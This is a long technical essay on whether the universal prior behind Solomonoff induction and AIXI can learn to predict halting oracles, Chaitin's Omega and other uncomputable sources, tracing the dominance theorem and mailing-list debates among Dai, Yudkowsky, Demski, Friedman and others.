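Evidence can raise some probabilities from zero. If a pointer spins and stops at random on a circle, the probability that it stops at exactly 90 degrees, or at any other exact angle, is zero. Yet it must stop somewhere, so anyone who learns the exact angle learns that an event of probability zero has occurred. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* notes that philosophers usually set such cases aside and define P(H | E) as P(H and E) / P(E), which requires P(E) to be positive. Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi instead treated conditional probability as basic, which lets P(H | E) have a value even when P(E) is zero. On their approach, a hypothesis can rise from zero to a positive probability when an event of probability zero occurs.

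Popper's and Rényi's theories of conditional probability do not help AIXI, because they depart from the usual formula only when the evidence has probability zero. When P(E) is positive, a hypothesis H with probability zero stays at zero, because P(H and E) cannot exceed P(H). AIXI's evidence is always a finite string of percepts, and ξ gives every such string a positive probability. The infinite record of a true oracle's answers would have probability zero, but at any time the agent has seen only a finite part of it.

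## What the agent predicts when it meets a halting oracle

The AI in Dai's story attributes the black box's perfect record to "pure chance". An agent with the universal prior would soon drop that explanation, because its model class also contains environments that give the right answers for a reason. Each of these matches a true oracle on programs up to a certain length but is unreliable beyond it. The agent can therefore learn to predict the box with very few mistakes while still assigning zero probability to the box being an oracle.

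### A short table that answers a billion questions

The answers to a large set of halting questions contain little information, as Gregory Chaitin explains in *From Philosophy to Program Size*. If we know how many of N programs halt, we can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest will run forever. The count is a number between 0 and N, so it takes only about log₂ N bits to write down. The answers to a million halting questions therefore contain about 20 bits of information.

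The first m binary digits of Ω determine which self-delimiting programs of up to m bits halt. We run all programs until the running total that approaches Ω from below reaches the number those digits give. For example, if m is 3 and the digits are 0.101, Ω lies between 5/8 and 6/8. Once the total reaches 5/8, no further program of three bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 1/8 and take the total above Ω.

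An environment can have the first m digits of Ω built in. When the agent submits a program of up to m bits, the environment uses these digits to determine whether the program halts, and answers correctly. When the agent submits a longer program, the environment answers by tossing a coin. A Turing machine with access to coin flips can do this, so the environment is in AIXI's model class. Its description needs m bits for the digits, about 2 log₂ m bits to mark where they end, and c bits for the fixed instructions.

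The environment's weight is therefore at least about 2^(−(m + 2 log₂ m + c)), and it gives probability one to every correct answer about programs of up to m bits. Since the mixture ξ includes this environment's term, ξ gives any record of such answers at least that much probability. If the box's answers are the agent's only percepts, it follows that

total log loss ≤ about m + 2 log₂ m + c bits,

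however many questions the agent asks and in whatever order.

This bound follows from two standard results. The first is that the universal prior dominates every member of its own class, which also limited the losses on the two-headed coin. The second, which Tadaki (2009) attributes to Chaitin in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, is that the first n bits of Ω solve the halting problem for inputs of up to n bits on the machine that defines Ω. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin calls these bits an irredundant representation of the answers, so a much shorter table would not work.

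There are at most 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, self-delimiting programs of up to 30 bits. For m = 30, the bound on the agent's total loss is about 40 bits plus c. A predictor that treated every answer as a coin toss would lose more than a billion bits on a set of 2³⁰ questions. The agent loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, so it can do this at most about 40 + c times in a billion questions.

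The constant c depends on the universal machine and could easily be larger than 40. Chaitin's proof that the digits of Ω are incompressible uses a similar procedure, which takes about a page of code, or thousands of bits, in his version of LISP. If c were 10,000, the table would outweigh luck after about 10,000 correct answers, which would take about fourteen months at one question an hour.

A cruder environment, which runs each program for a fixed number of steps and answers "no" if it hasn't halted, would probably overtake luck much sooner. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) reports a result of Calude and Stay that most programs either halt quickly or never halt. A modest time limit would therefore give the right answer for most programs, and the table would be needed only for those that halt after the limit.

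### A box that emits the digits of Ω

Suppose the aliens sell a different box, which prints the binary digits of Ω one after another. The agent loses about one bit per digit on this box, and this loss does not fall over time. If a computable predictor did appreciably better, we could use its probabilities to compress the digits by giving likelier continuations shorter codes. But the digits are incompressible, so any reduction in length stays small however many digits the box prints. The same limit applies to the agent's own uncomputable mixture.

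A person who correctly believed the box was printing Ω would do no better, because she could not compute the next digit either. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2001) used Java programs and mathematical proofs to work out the first 64 digits of Ω for one particular machine. Someone who knew their result could predict those 64 digits perfectly, but would then lose a bit per digit like everyone else.

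The owner of a halting oracle can also use it to get the binary digits of Ω by asking whether the running total ever passes 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer gives her one more digit and adds about one bit to the agent's loss. The loss bound still holds because the programs needed to name the fractions also get longer.

The agent's losses on a true oracle therefore depend on which questions it asks. If it works through all programs in order of length, each extra bit of length roughly doubles the number of questions but adds only about one bit to the bound. The average loss per answer therefore falls towards zero, even though the total keeps growing.

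### A physical constant that encodes halting

In 2011 Joshua Zelinsky, posting online as JoshuaZ, imagined physicists finding a theory of everything with one undetermined constant, perhaps the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. They work out many of its binary digits, and somebody notices that the nth digit seems to be 1 exactly when the nth Turing machine halts on a blank tape, in some natural numbering of the machines. The pattern holds for a large number of digits, although nobody can confirm some of the zeros. Zelinsky thought we should then consider the hypothesis that the digits really follow this simple uncomputable rule, which an agent can never do if its prior gives the rule zero probability.

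AIXI would still predict the constant well. By Chaitin's counting argument, an environment with about 20 stored bits and some fixed instructions reproduces its first million digits.

Zelinsky considered a computable rival in which the nth digit is 1 when the nth machine halts within K steps, for some very large K. He found this intuitively more complicated than the original rule. A reader replied that it seemed much simpler than an uncomputable universe. Zelinsky answered that enough testing could push K up without limit, and that K would eventually become so complex that the uncomputable rule would be simpler.

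He is right that K must become more complex, but its complexity grows far more slowly than its size. The number 10^100, for example, is enormous but takes only six characters to type. Dmytro Taranovsky (2004), in *Re: On Hypercomputation*, describes a choice of K with a very short description for a similar problem. A program can store whichever machine below a given size runs longest before halting, then run it, count its steps, and use the count as K. For self-delimiting programs of up to m bits, storing the slowest one takes at most m bits, so this rival program takes at most m + c bits, slightly fewer than the Ω table. K grows faster than any computable function of m, but its description grows by only about one bit each time m increases by one.

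### Testing Friedman's crystal ball

Logicians on the Foundations of Mathematics email list argued in March 2004, more than a year before Dai wrote his story, about how anyone could distinguish a true oracle from one of these imitations. In *Crystal Ball Theory*, Friedman (2004) had imagined a sealed device that "Hyperaliens" leave in the Nevada desert. It accepts any Turing machine with at most 100 rules and reports within moments whether the machine halts on an empty tape. Only finitely many machines are that small, so a finite table could hold all the answers. AIXI's model class therefore contains an exact copy of the crystal ball, which is not a hypercomputer in the strict sense.

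Even this limited device raises a problem of trust. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, believed he could write a machine of about 100 rules that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. He asked whether anyone has proved the conjecture if the ball indicates that this machine never halts. Friedman (2004), in a reply under the same title, claimed that suitable black-box experiments would give a "proof" more convincing than anything we know in science and engineering outside mathematics. Hazen (2004), in *Tangential Epistemological Comment*, preferred to call this evidence, and added that evidence can be rationally more convincing than a published proof, since authors and referees make mistakes.

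In *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004), Timothy Chow introduced a second group of aliens who call the first group charlatans. The second group says the hyperaliens have monitored human mathematics and filled the ball with the answers humans can check. They offer instead a conventional computer 10¹⁰⁰ times more powerful than ours. Chow saw no real difference between choosing to believe one group and choosing to believe the other.

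In *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, Friedman (2004) thought that random questions could refute this "paranoia". He also suggested asking the second group for a Turing machine that the ball gets wrong, which they should be able to supply if the ball is a fraud. In a message the next day, he described a testing programme that uses hard mathematical statements P(n), one for each 100-bit number n. Over many years, officials draw about 100 of these numbers at random and offer prizes for settling each case. Mathematicians take about a century on average to settle one, and the ball turns out to be right every time.

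If the ball were wrong about 5 per cent of these statements, it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests. Passing would therefore be strong evidence that the ball is right about nearly all of them. The aliens could not have passed by copying known results, because nobody had settled the cases when the officials drew the numbers. But mathematicians eventually settled every case by finding a proof, so a box that searched for proofs quickly enough would also have passed.

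### Impostors that search for proofs

Participants in a later online discussion of the universal prior described an impostor of this sort. It uses a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. If S contains a proof shorter than N bits that a program halts, the impostor outputs "halts". Otherwise, it outputs "never halts". They set N to 3^^^3, a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. An ordinary Turing machine could run this search, so the impostor has a positive weight in AIXI's prior.

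One participant proposed a program, P, to expose the impostor. P goes through every proof in S shorter than N bits and lists the programs that these proofs show to halt. If P is on the list, it loops for ever; otherwise, it halts. If S proves only true statements, P cannot be on the list, because it would then loop despite a proof that it halts. P therefore halts, and the impostor's output that P never halts is wrong.

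The testers don't have to run P, because anyone who trusts S can conclude from the argument above that P halts. This answers another participant's objection that P would have to analyse about 2^N cases, which nobody could do in the lifetime of the universe. The harder problem is that the testers have to guess which system the impostor uses. An impostor with a stronger system that can prove S reliable could find a short proof that P halts and answer correctly. The testers would then need a new program aimed at the stronger system, and a reason to trust that system too.

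### Confirming that a program never halts

Running a program until it stops confirms the box's answer "halts" or refutes its answer "never halts". No finite run can confirm "never halts" or refute "halts", because a program that is still running may just be very slow.

Chow accepted that testers could make a lot of progress with questions that have a time limit, such as whether a program halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Computer scientists know how to write a long calculation as a proof that a checker can verify with high probability by reading a few random parts. Chow doubted that anything similar could exist for the claim that a program never halts, and without it testers couldn't tell the two groups of aliens apart.

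A recent theorem gives a way round this under special conditions. Lin (2025), in *MIP^co = coRE*, studies a verifier who questions two provers with unlimited computing power who cannot communicate but may share quantum entanglement. For any program, the verifier can construct a game that the provers can win every time if the program never halts, but less than half the time if it halts. If the program halts, their chance of winning twenty rounds in a row is less than one in a million. Ji, Natarajan, Vidick and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, had already proved a matching result that lets the verifier confirm that a program halts without running it.

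Lin's theorem relies on the commuting-operator model of entanglement, which is more general than the usual one. Nobody knows whether physical entanglement ever requires the extra generality. An experiment could in principle test this, but the known game for doing so has around 10²⁰ possible questions and answers.

The verifier also has to know that the provers are isolated. Provers in secret contact could share their questions and search for a winning pair of answers without solving the halting problem. AIXI's model class includes environments that do this, so the agent's hypotheses could account for a long run of wins.

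### Whether finite evidence could justify belief in an oracle

Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, accepted that an unknown physical process might compute the uncomputable, but argued that recognising such a process would be "fraught with difficulty" because we can observe only finitely many outputs. The philosopher Neil Tennant went further and suggested that if nobody could know that a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact about whether it is one. Jones (2004), in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, replied that the claim that a device is a hypercomputer is as knowable as any other empirical generalisation, such as special relativity, and that it is easy to see how an experiment might falsify it.

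*An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* (Leshem, 2006) shows that falsification is harder than Jones suggests. Leshem's tester gives a verdict after every digit a box prints and may change it at any time. No computable method can guarantee that the verdicts eventually settle on "accept" if the box prints a particular uncomputable sequence and on "reject" if it prints any other.

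To see why, suppose that a method succeeds, and that on the true sequence it never rejects after the thousandth digit. Every other sequence must then produce a rejection at some later point. The strings that have not yet done so form a tree with only one infinite path. A program could follow that path by waiting for the side branches to die out, as in the earlier argument about M, so the sequence would be computable after all. (One step in Leshem's published proof does not follow, but this argument gives the same theorem.)

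The theorem rules out a computable test that works on every possible sequence, but a Bayesian doesn't need one to become confident that an oracle is real. Suppose we move one millionth of the prior in AIXI's mixture ξ to the hypothesis that the oracle is real. This hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a record of correct answers, while ξ assigns it 2^(−L), where L is the original agent's log loss in bits. The record therefore multiplies the odds on the oracle by 2^L, so the original agent's loss equals the evidence for the oracle in bits. The new agent reaches even odds after about 20 bits of evidence.

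A billion answers about programs of up to 30 bits provide at most about 40 + c bits of evidence in total against all the computable rivals combined. Questions whose answers spell out Ω are far more informative, each providing about one bit in the long run. But this calculation assumes an ideal agent that can work out what a true oracle would say. Human testers cannot check the digits of Ω beyond some point, so they cannot use the best evidence.

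People would therefore need a theory that explains why the box works. In 1998, Joe Shipman had suggested on the same email list that we could prove, within a mathematical theory of physics, that a device is a halting oracle, much as we prove an ordinary computer correct. Vorobey (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, objected that we normally prove algorithms correct, and an algorithm is separate from any device. An oracle has no algorithm to examine, so people would have to rely on the physics.

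Taranovsky imagined that people might come to trust the physics if a theory made many predictions that depended on an analysis of infinite sets, experiments confirmed them, and the theory and experiments together gave seemingly correct answers to famous open problems. Chow replied that ordinary computers could produce all of this, and that any finite set of answers extends to a computable function.

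Chow is right about the function, but a similar point applies to every law of physics. Any finite set of measurements also fits a law that breaks down just beyond the tested range. Physicists don't usually take such a law seriously without a reason for the breakdown, and a person could treat a halting box with an unexplained limit the same way. Finite evidence could then support belief in a true oracle about as well as it supports other unlimited generalisations, if the person gave the oracle some probability to begin with. AIXI's prior reverses this preference, because a halting box that works for programs of up to m bits takes about m bits to describe, while no program can describe one without a limit.

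## The reply that every computable reasoner is already in the mixture

The Ω table shows that an agent with the universal prior can predict a halting oracle with very few mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave a more general defence of the prior, covering any uncomputable process, on the One Logic mailing list on 28 May 2009. Earlier that day, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) had agreed with another member, Abram Demski, that an uncomputable universe is conceivable and that a truly universal prior should allow for one.

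Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's distribution is meant to do at least as well as any computable probability distribution that someone might apply to the universe, and that it does not assume the universe itself is computable. A person who reasons about halting oracles by computable means is applying such a distribution. In that case, he wrote, "your ratiocinations appear somewhere in Solomonoff induction".

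### The dominance theorem

A computable predictor ρ is a program that reads the digits so far and calculates a probability for each possible next digit. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the digits that actually came gives ρ(x), its probability for the whole string x. The theorem behind Yudkowsky's reply is that for every computable predictor ρ and every finite string x,

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ρ(x) + K(ρ),

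where K(ρ) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting description of ρ. In other words, M's log loss never exceeds ρ's by more than K(ρ) bits.

ρ is one of the hypotheses in M's mixture, with a weight of at least 2^(−K(ρ)), so it contributes at least 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x) to M(x). The other hypotheses can only add to the total, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x). Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives the theorem.

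The proof assumes nothing about where x came from, so the inequality holds whether a fair coin, a halting oracle or an adversary produced it. It also holds at every length, so the gap between M and ρ stays below K(ρ) even on an infinite sequence. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes dominance as the key to the strong convergence results for Solomonoff's method, which show that M's predictions approach the true probabilities. Unlike the bound against ρ, those results require the true law to be in M's class.

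Hutter uses the theorem in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* to answer a worry about coins with an uncomputable bias, such as Ω. The worry is that M's class omits the law of this coin, while a statistician who spreads a prior evenly over all biases between 0 and 1 includes the true bias. The statistician's probability of heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). A very short program can compute this, so M's loss can exceed the statistician's by at most the length of that program in bits. After n tosses, the statistician has lost about ½ log₂ n bits more, on average, than someone who knew the bias exactly, which is about 10 bits after a million tosses.

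### How large the constant could be

Suppose ρ is a one-megabyte program, or 8 million bits. It gives one of the two possible digits a probability of 90 per cent each time and is right nine times in ten, though the pattern of its mistakes may be uncomputable. It loses about 0.469 bits per digit on average, whereas treating every digit as a coin toss loses one bit. After a billion digits, ρ has lost about 469 million bits and M at most 477 million, so the constant of 8 million bits hardly matters by then. It matters a great deal at the start, because the bound on M's loss doesn't fall below the coin-toss loss until about 15 million digits have arrived, which would take about 1,700 years at the aliens' rate of one an hour.

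For a predictor the size of a human brain, the constant could be far larger. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If recording where each one leads and how strong it is took 50 bits, a full description would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits. An agent that lost one bit an hour would take about 570 billion years, some forty times the age of the universe, to fall that far behind, so the guarantee would be of no practical use to a customer of the aliens.

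This estimate is crude and probably much too high. The theorem uses the shortest program that makes the same predictions, and a program that forecasts the box's answers as a person does may be far shorter than a description of her whole brain. The constant also applies only once in the agent's life. After the agent has seen a history y, its further losses can exceed ρ's by at most −log₂ w_ρ(y), where w_ρ(y) is the posterior weight of ρ. If ρ has predicted the agent's earlier percepts better than the rest of the mixture did, its weight has risen and this bound is below K(ρ).

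### Using a signal that nobody can foresee

The mixture can also use an uncomputable signal that it cannot predict. A later defender of Yudkowsky's reply gave the example of two boxes that emit the same digits of Ω. Suppose they take turns, so that the agent sees each digit first from the left box and then from the right. A short program can give each digit from the left box a probability of one half and then predict that the right box will repeat it. After a million pairs, this program has lost a million bits, all on the left box, so M loses at most a million bits plus the length of the program. A predictor that treated the boxes' outputs as independent coin tosses would lose two million bits.

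The left box's digits can also help predict other uncomputable devices. Suppose we replace the right box with a halting oracle. Once the left box has printed m digits of Ω, a program can use them to determine whether any self-delimiting program of up to m bits halts. The mixture therefore includes a hypothesis that treats the left box's digits as coin tosses, then predicts the right box's answers as if those tosses were the digits of Ω. Unlike the Ω table, which had to store m digits, this hypothesis reads them from the left box as they appear. If the digits were wrong, its calculation might never finish, and it would print nothing more. M's class includes such programs, and the proof of the theorem covers them.

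The hypothesis just described predicts that the signal will remain useful. This answers an objection to the defender's argument, which was that the agent would regard the signal's past usefulness as a coincidence and have no reason to expect it to last. Each time the oracle gives the answer that the digits imply, the hypothesis gains weight relative to any that treats the two boxes as unrelated. The agent ends up relying on the left box much as a person would who believed it was printing Ω.

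A person might also use the left box to find out whether a program on her laptop will ever stop. AIXI would gain little from using the box for this, because its mixture already contains a hypothesis that simulates the laptop. The signal is most useful to the agent when it is relevant to something else uncomputable.

### Possible worlds or methods of reasoning

Yudkowsky's reply reinterprets the terms in M's mixture without changing the mathematics. On the usual interpretation, each program describes a possible world, and its weight is the probability that this world is the real one. Leaving out the oracle then amounts to being certain that there isn't one.

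*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* defends the omission on this interpretation by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis. It argues that the computable laws cover essentially every natural environment anyone could conceive of, since we can design an algorithm for any task we can describe precisely. The halting problem is a counterexample to that premise, because we can describe it precisely but no algorithm solves it.

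We can instead treat each program as a method of making forecasts, and its weight as how much the mixture relies on that method. The mixture then has no program for the oracle because no computable method can forecast all of the oracle's answers. This interpretation needs the Church–Turing thesis only in its original sense, as a claim about what a person can calculate by following rules. Demski suggested a comparison with first-order logic, which assumes that a computer can run the logic but not that the things it describes are computable.

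For a closer parallel, Dai considered a language containing every truth that a computable mind could prove. Demski pointed out that this language would contain every true sentence of finite length, because for each one there is a trivial computable logic that prints it. The difficulty is knowing which logic to trust. M's mixture likewise contains many programs that happen to give the right answers to the next thousand questions. Their lengths determine their initial weights, and the evidence determines how those weights change.

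Treating hypotheses as methods suits a passive predictor better than it suits AIXI. To choose an action, AIXI uses each hypothesis to predict the results of actions it may never take. The dominance theorem compares losses only on the percepts the agent receives. A method could forecast these very well and still be badly wrong about the results of actions the agent has not tried.

### Whether predicting like a believer amounts to believing

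The argument resumed in July 2010, when Dai published *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, an essay on why humans can do philosophy at all. Dai claimed that philosophers had realized the universal prior is probably wrong or incomplete, but that an agent programmed with that prior never could. A reader supported him with the example of the black box, which would soon convince a human but never the agent.

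Yudkowsky answered that AIXI would predict the box, and the rest of the universe based on the box's output, just as well as any human could, because the human was "in there somewhere". Another reader asked how AIXI could pick out the right human from all the mistaken predictors in the mixture. It does so by ordinary conditioning. The reader who had raised the black box thought about Yudkowsky's answer for two days and then withdrew the objection. He had thought the prior was over programs that generate universes, and now understood it to be over programs that generate sequences of sensory input.

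Others in the discussion thought the disagreement would disappear if people defined "believe". If believing in an oracle means having learned to trust its answers, AIXI can come to believe in one, at least for programs up to some length. But people who call the box a true oracle usually mean that it would be right about every program, including those nobody will ever submit, and M gives that claim a probability of zero.

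The dominance theorem shows that every computable predictor has the same limitation. Suppose the box answers questions about programs 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, and some computable ρ assigned probability at least 1/2 to all its answers being correct. Then ρ would assign at least 1/2 to every finite run of correct answers, and M would assign each run at least ½ · 2^(−K(ρ)). But M's probability for the correct answers shrinks towards zero as the run grows, so no such ρ exists.

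This is a problem for both sides. A person may say she is 90 per cent sure the box is a true oracle. But if a program can calculate all her forecasts of its answers, and the forecasts fit together as probabilities should, they imply a probability of zero that the box will always be right. Yudkowsky's mixture contains her forecasting method but not her 90 per cent, so M can match her forecasts, up to the constant, without including her opinion about the box. If she wants her forecasts to agree with that opinion, she needs probabilities that no program can calculate.

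Dai drew a similar distinction in the 2010 discussion. He thought a human could do better on statements such as "this black box is a halting-problem oracle", but conceded that these are not predictions of sensory experience. Demski had earlier accepted that no computable approach could beat M by more than a constant, but he wanted a prior with other virtues, including "explicit recognition of a halting oracle in the environment". Someone who only wants good forecasts doesn't need this recognition, but someone who asks Earth's guardian whether the aliens are telling the truth does.

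### Rivals outside the guarantee

The theorem compares M with computable predictors but does not guarantee that either will predict well. When a box prints the digits of Ω, M does no worse than any human forecaster because the human forecasters fail too. Demski also noted that beating every computable predictor does not show that M is the best choice, since some uncomputable priors dominate M.

Dai accepted that a computable human could not beat the universal distribution in a prediction game, but asked what would happen if the human augmented himself with uncomputable physics and began "thinking uncomputable thoughts". A woman with a private halting oracle could calculate each digit of Ω before the box printed it, so she would lose nothing while M lost about a bit per digit. No constant bounds this gap, because no program can carry out her method.

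Dai wondered whether a Bayesian agent could do the same. He first thought it could not, because it is not supposed to change its prior. But it might build a hypercomputer as an external aid, and the two together might then act like an agent with an uncomputable prior. The example of the two boxes suggests that this can work for forecasting. If the agent can consult the oracle before each digit of Ω appears, the oracle replaces the left box and the printer replaces the right one. The agent still cannot predict the oracle's answers, but it can learn to predict the printer from them. The woman keeps her advantage only if she has answers the agent never sees.

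The reply also assumes that ordinary human reasoning is computable. A critic of a later version objected that we have no separate evidence for this. We think brains are computable largely because we think physics is, and in a world with uncomputable physics, brains might be uncomputable too. The defender answered that the agent could treat any uncomputable intuitions as part of its environment and learn to exploit them. As with the private oracle, this works only if the agent observes the intuitions in time.

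M is uncomputable, and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* reports that if a program can calculate a predictor's probabilities to any desired accuracy, that predictor fails to dominate some computable rival. We can construct such a rival by running the program and always choosing as the next digit one that the predictor rates no more likely than the other, allowing for a small error in the calculation. The predictor loses about one bit or more on every digit. But the sequence is computable, since a program produced it, so another program can predict it without any loss, and the gap between the two grows without limit. Yudkowsky's guarantee therefore holds for an ideal predictor, while any AI that runs on a real computer would have only a weaker one.

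### Probabilities that people can name but not compute

On 11 June 2009, Yudkowsky restated his argument as a bound on accumulated log scores. Dai agreed it was probably right, but only if the computable rival has to write its probabilities as ordinary numbers. He imagined a person who assigns probability 1/BB(100) to the next symbol being 0, where BB is the Busy Beaver function. She has a definite belief and can reason about it, although she cannot work out the probability's value. Dai saw no reason to forbid such beliefs, and thought M would no longer be guaranteed the best forecasts if we allowed them.

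The example doesn't work as it stands. The Busy Beaver function is uncomputable, but BB(100) is a single whole number, and some program prints it. That program can store the rules of the 100-state machine with the largest output, which take fewer than 3,000 bits, and run them. We may never know which machine it is, but M's mixture includes every program, so it includes a predictor that gives 0 a probability of exactly 1/BB(100). M's total log loss can exceed this predictor's by at most 3,000 bits plus a constant.

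When readers pointed this out in a later discussion, Dai said that he should have used BB(2^100). A reader answered that this number is computable too. That is true, but its shortest program is enormous. Anyone who knew BB(2^100) could use it to find roughly the first 2^100 digits of Ω, which are incompressible, so the program must be at least about 10³⁰ bits long. A person can name the number in a few symbols and give it a substantial probability, but M must give it a tiny one. The theorem still holds, but its constant is so large that no agent could live long enough to benefit from the theorem.

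Dai had already given a stronger version on 12 June 2009, using a sequence that no program can print. It has BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. A person could believe that the probability of a 1 in place i is the ith digit of this sequence. This belief has a short, exact definition, but no program can calculate it for every i, because such a program would also compute BB(2^n) for every n. If the digits do follow the sequence, and we score her by the probabilities her belief defines, her loss is zero. M's loss grows without limit, so she beats M by more than any constant.

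However, M falls behind very slowly. By Taranovsky's method, one hypothesis in its mixture can store the longest-running halting machine with up to 1,024 states and use that machine's running time to compute every Busy Beaver value up to BB(1,024). This takes fewer than 40,000 bits plus a constant, and M loses no more than that many bits by the end of the corresponding run of ones, which comes after more than BB(1,024) digits.

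We should also be careful about giving people credit for probabilities they can name but not calculate. Someone could name the probability of a 1 as "one if the next digit turns out to be a 1, and zero otherwise" and get a perfect score on every sequence. Dai's examples avoid this trick because the person chooses a mathematical definition in advance, and the digits may prove it wrong. Still, nobody without a hypercomputer could use that definition to calculate the person's score for every digit. Demski suggested calling such beliefs incompletely specified, because the person's logic can prove some facts about the probabilities but not others.

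A critic objected that the person in these examples has an unfair advantage because she knows that the sequence comes from the Busy Beaver function and AIXI does not. Dai admitted that how anyone could learn this is a deep problem, much like telling a real oracle from an impostor. But defenders of the universal prior usually argue that it can match even a computable rival with inside knowledge, so they cannot object to well-informed rivals when the environment is uncomputable.

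Dai thought named probabilities were mainly useful for choosing between actions. A person may be able to prove that one action has a higher expected value than another, even if she can't compute either value. Yudkowsky found this part of the argument "potentially convincing". In 2010 he conceded that, in a hypercomputable world, an agent that represented its beliefs in logic might make better decisions than one that represented them as programs. He still denied that it could better predict what it would experience.

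## Decisions in uncomputable worlds

The dominance theorem limits how much more log loss, in bits, M can accumulate than a computable predictor. But AIXI's goal is reward, which depends on its actions, and a tiny error in a probability can change an action completely. Suppose a player wins a dollar for guessing the next binary digit correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Changing the player's probability of a 0 from 50.001 to 49.999 per cent changes the log loss by less than 0.0001 bits but reverses the guess.

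In a computable world such errors do little harm. If the true law is in the mixture, M's probabilities approach the true ones, and picking the less likely digit in a near-tie barely raises the expected number of errors. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on AIXI's computability, cite a bound under which, if someone who knows the computable law makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term proportional to √E. When the law is missing from the mixture, the less likely digit can turn up after every near-tie.

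### An adversary that reverses every guess

On 10 June 2009, Dai described an adversary that uses a hypercomputer to produce a sequence of 0s and 1s. Before each digit, it computes which one the universal predictor will guess and produces the other, so the predictor is always wrong. Dai compared the predictor with a program that always guesses 0. This program is right whenever the predictor guesses 1, which must happen infinitely often. If the predictor guessed only 0 from some point on, every later digit would be 1, and the predictor would soon learn such a simple pattern.

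The constant guesser is right about half the time, or about 500,000 times in a million rounds, while the predictor is never right. M gives each digit that appears a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least n bits in n rounds. If 60 per cent of the digits were 0s, the statistician in the earlier coin example, who predicts from the counts so far, would lose only about 0.971n bits. M's loss can exceed hers by at most a constant, so the share of 0s can't stay at 60 per cent. The same argument rules out any share other than one half.

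Yet the adversary hardly worsens M's log loss. Ebtekar (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, bounds this loss from above and below. The adversary at least halves M's probability for the record in each round, so after n rounds that probability is at most 2^(−n). It is also at least 2^(−n−c), because M includes a program of length c that copies out its remaining input, and this program alone gives every string of n digits that much probability. M's log loss is therefore between n and n + c bits.

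M's total loss can exceed a fair coin's by at most those c bits. Giving the next digit a probability of 49 per cent instead of 50 adds about 0.029 bits of loss. If c were 100, M could therefore give the next digit 49 per cent or less in at most about 3,430 rounds. A similar limit holds for any fixed margin below one half, so M's probabilities approach one half, even though its guesses are wrong every time.

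Much of the player's loss comes from the fixed stakes. *Does Solomonoff always win* compares the dollar-a-guess game with one in which players start with some money and choose how much of it to bet at even odds. A player who gives a digit probability p above one half and bets the fraction 2p − 1 of her money on it multiplies her money by 2p if she is right and by 2(1 − p) if she is wrong. If she takes her probabilities from M, her bets shrink as M becomes unsure, and the adversary can never reduce her money below a fixed fraction of the starting sum. A player who maximised expected money would instead bet everything on the likelier digit and lose it all in the first round.

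### Whether such an adversary matters

Yudkowsky replied with the story of the lady and the tiger, in which a prisoner must choose between two doors. An environment can always put the tiger behind the door that a given decision process will choose. Almost any other process then does better, including "always choose the door on the right". He thought this sort of reasoning assumed an adversary strictly more intelligent than the player, and he asked Dai for a more natural case.

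The trick works against every deterministic guesser. Ebtekar asked whether Hutter's guarantees for computable laws could extend to the actual losses on an arbitrary sequence, and the mathematician Tor Lattimore answered that they could not. For any deterministic guesser, there is a sequence on which it errs in all T rounds, while either "always 0" or "always 1" errs at most T/2 times on the same sequence.

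Hutter replied to Ebtekar that a player with only two possible guesses has to randomise. In the theory of prediction with expert advice, a player chooses among a set of strategies at random, with weights that depend on each strategy's past success. The player's expected shortfall against the best strategy in a finite set grows only like √T over T rounds, provided the environment cannot foresee the random choices. AIXI has no reason to randomise, because by its own calculation a mixture of two actions is never worth more than the better one.

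Yudkowsky's objection suggests that the adversary is a special case, but it does not show how rare such environments are. *Does Solomonoff always win* points out that calling them rare requires a prior over environments that includes the uncomputable ones, and M is not such a prior. The aliens in Dai's story could also carry out the attack, because a halting oracle would let them calculate M's probabilities to any desired precision and, barring exact ties, predict each guess. An oracle that only answers questions differs from this adversary because its answers do not depend on what the customer expects.

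### Dai's Busy Beaver betting game

On 12 June 2009, Dai gave an example without an adversary. It uses the sequence from his argument about named probabilities, which has runs of 1s of lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on, each followed by a 0. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1 and then sees the digit. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the digit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), whatever the digit.

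A person who knows the sequence should bet on 1 in all but the first few rounds. Suppose a run of BB(2^n) ones has just ended. Betting on 0 until the next 0 arrives wins her 1, while betting on 1 throughout wins her about BB(2^(n+1))/2^100, which is far more once n is large. She can prove this without calculating either BB value.

AIXI bets on 0 whenever it gives a 0 a probability above 2^(−100). After a run of length N ends, the agent has already seen N, so a hypothesis that the next run will have length 2N, 2N + 1 or 3N² + 4 needs only a few more bits. Such a hypothesis can easily have a weight above 2^(−100), and the agent then bets on 0 in the round where the hypothesis predicts one. A reader thought the agent would follow its best explanation, that no more 0s are coming. Dai answered that AIXI uses every explanation that still fits, and that "one more 0 after 2N ones" is only slightly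 less likely than "no more 0s".

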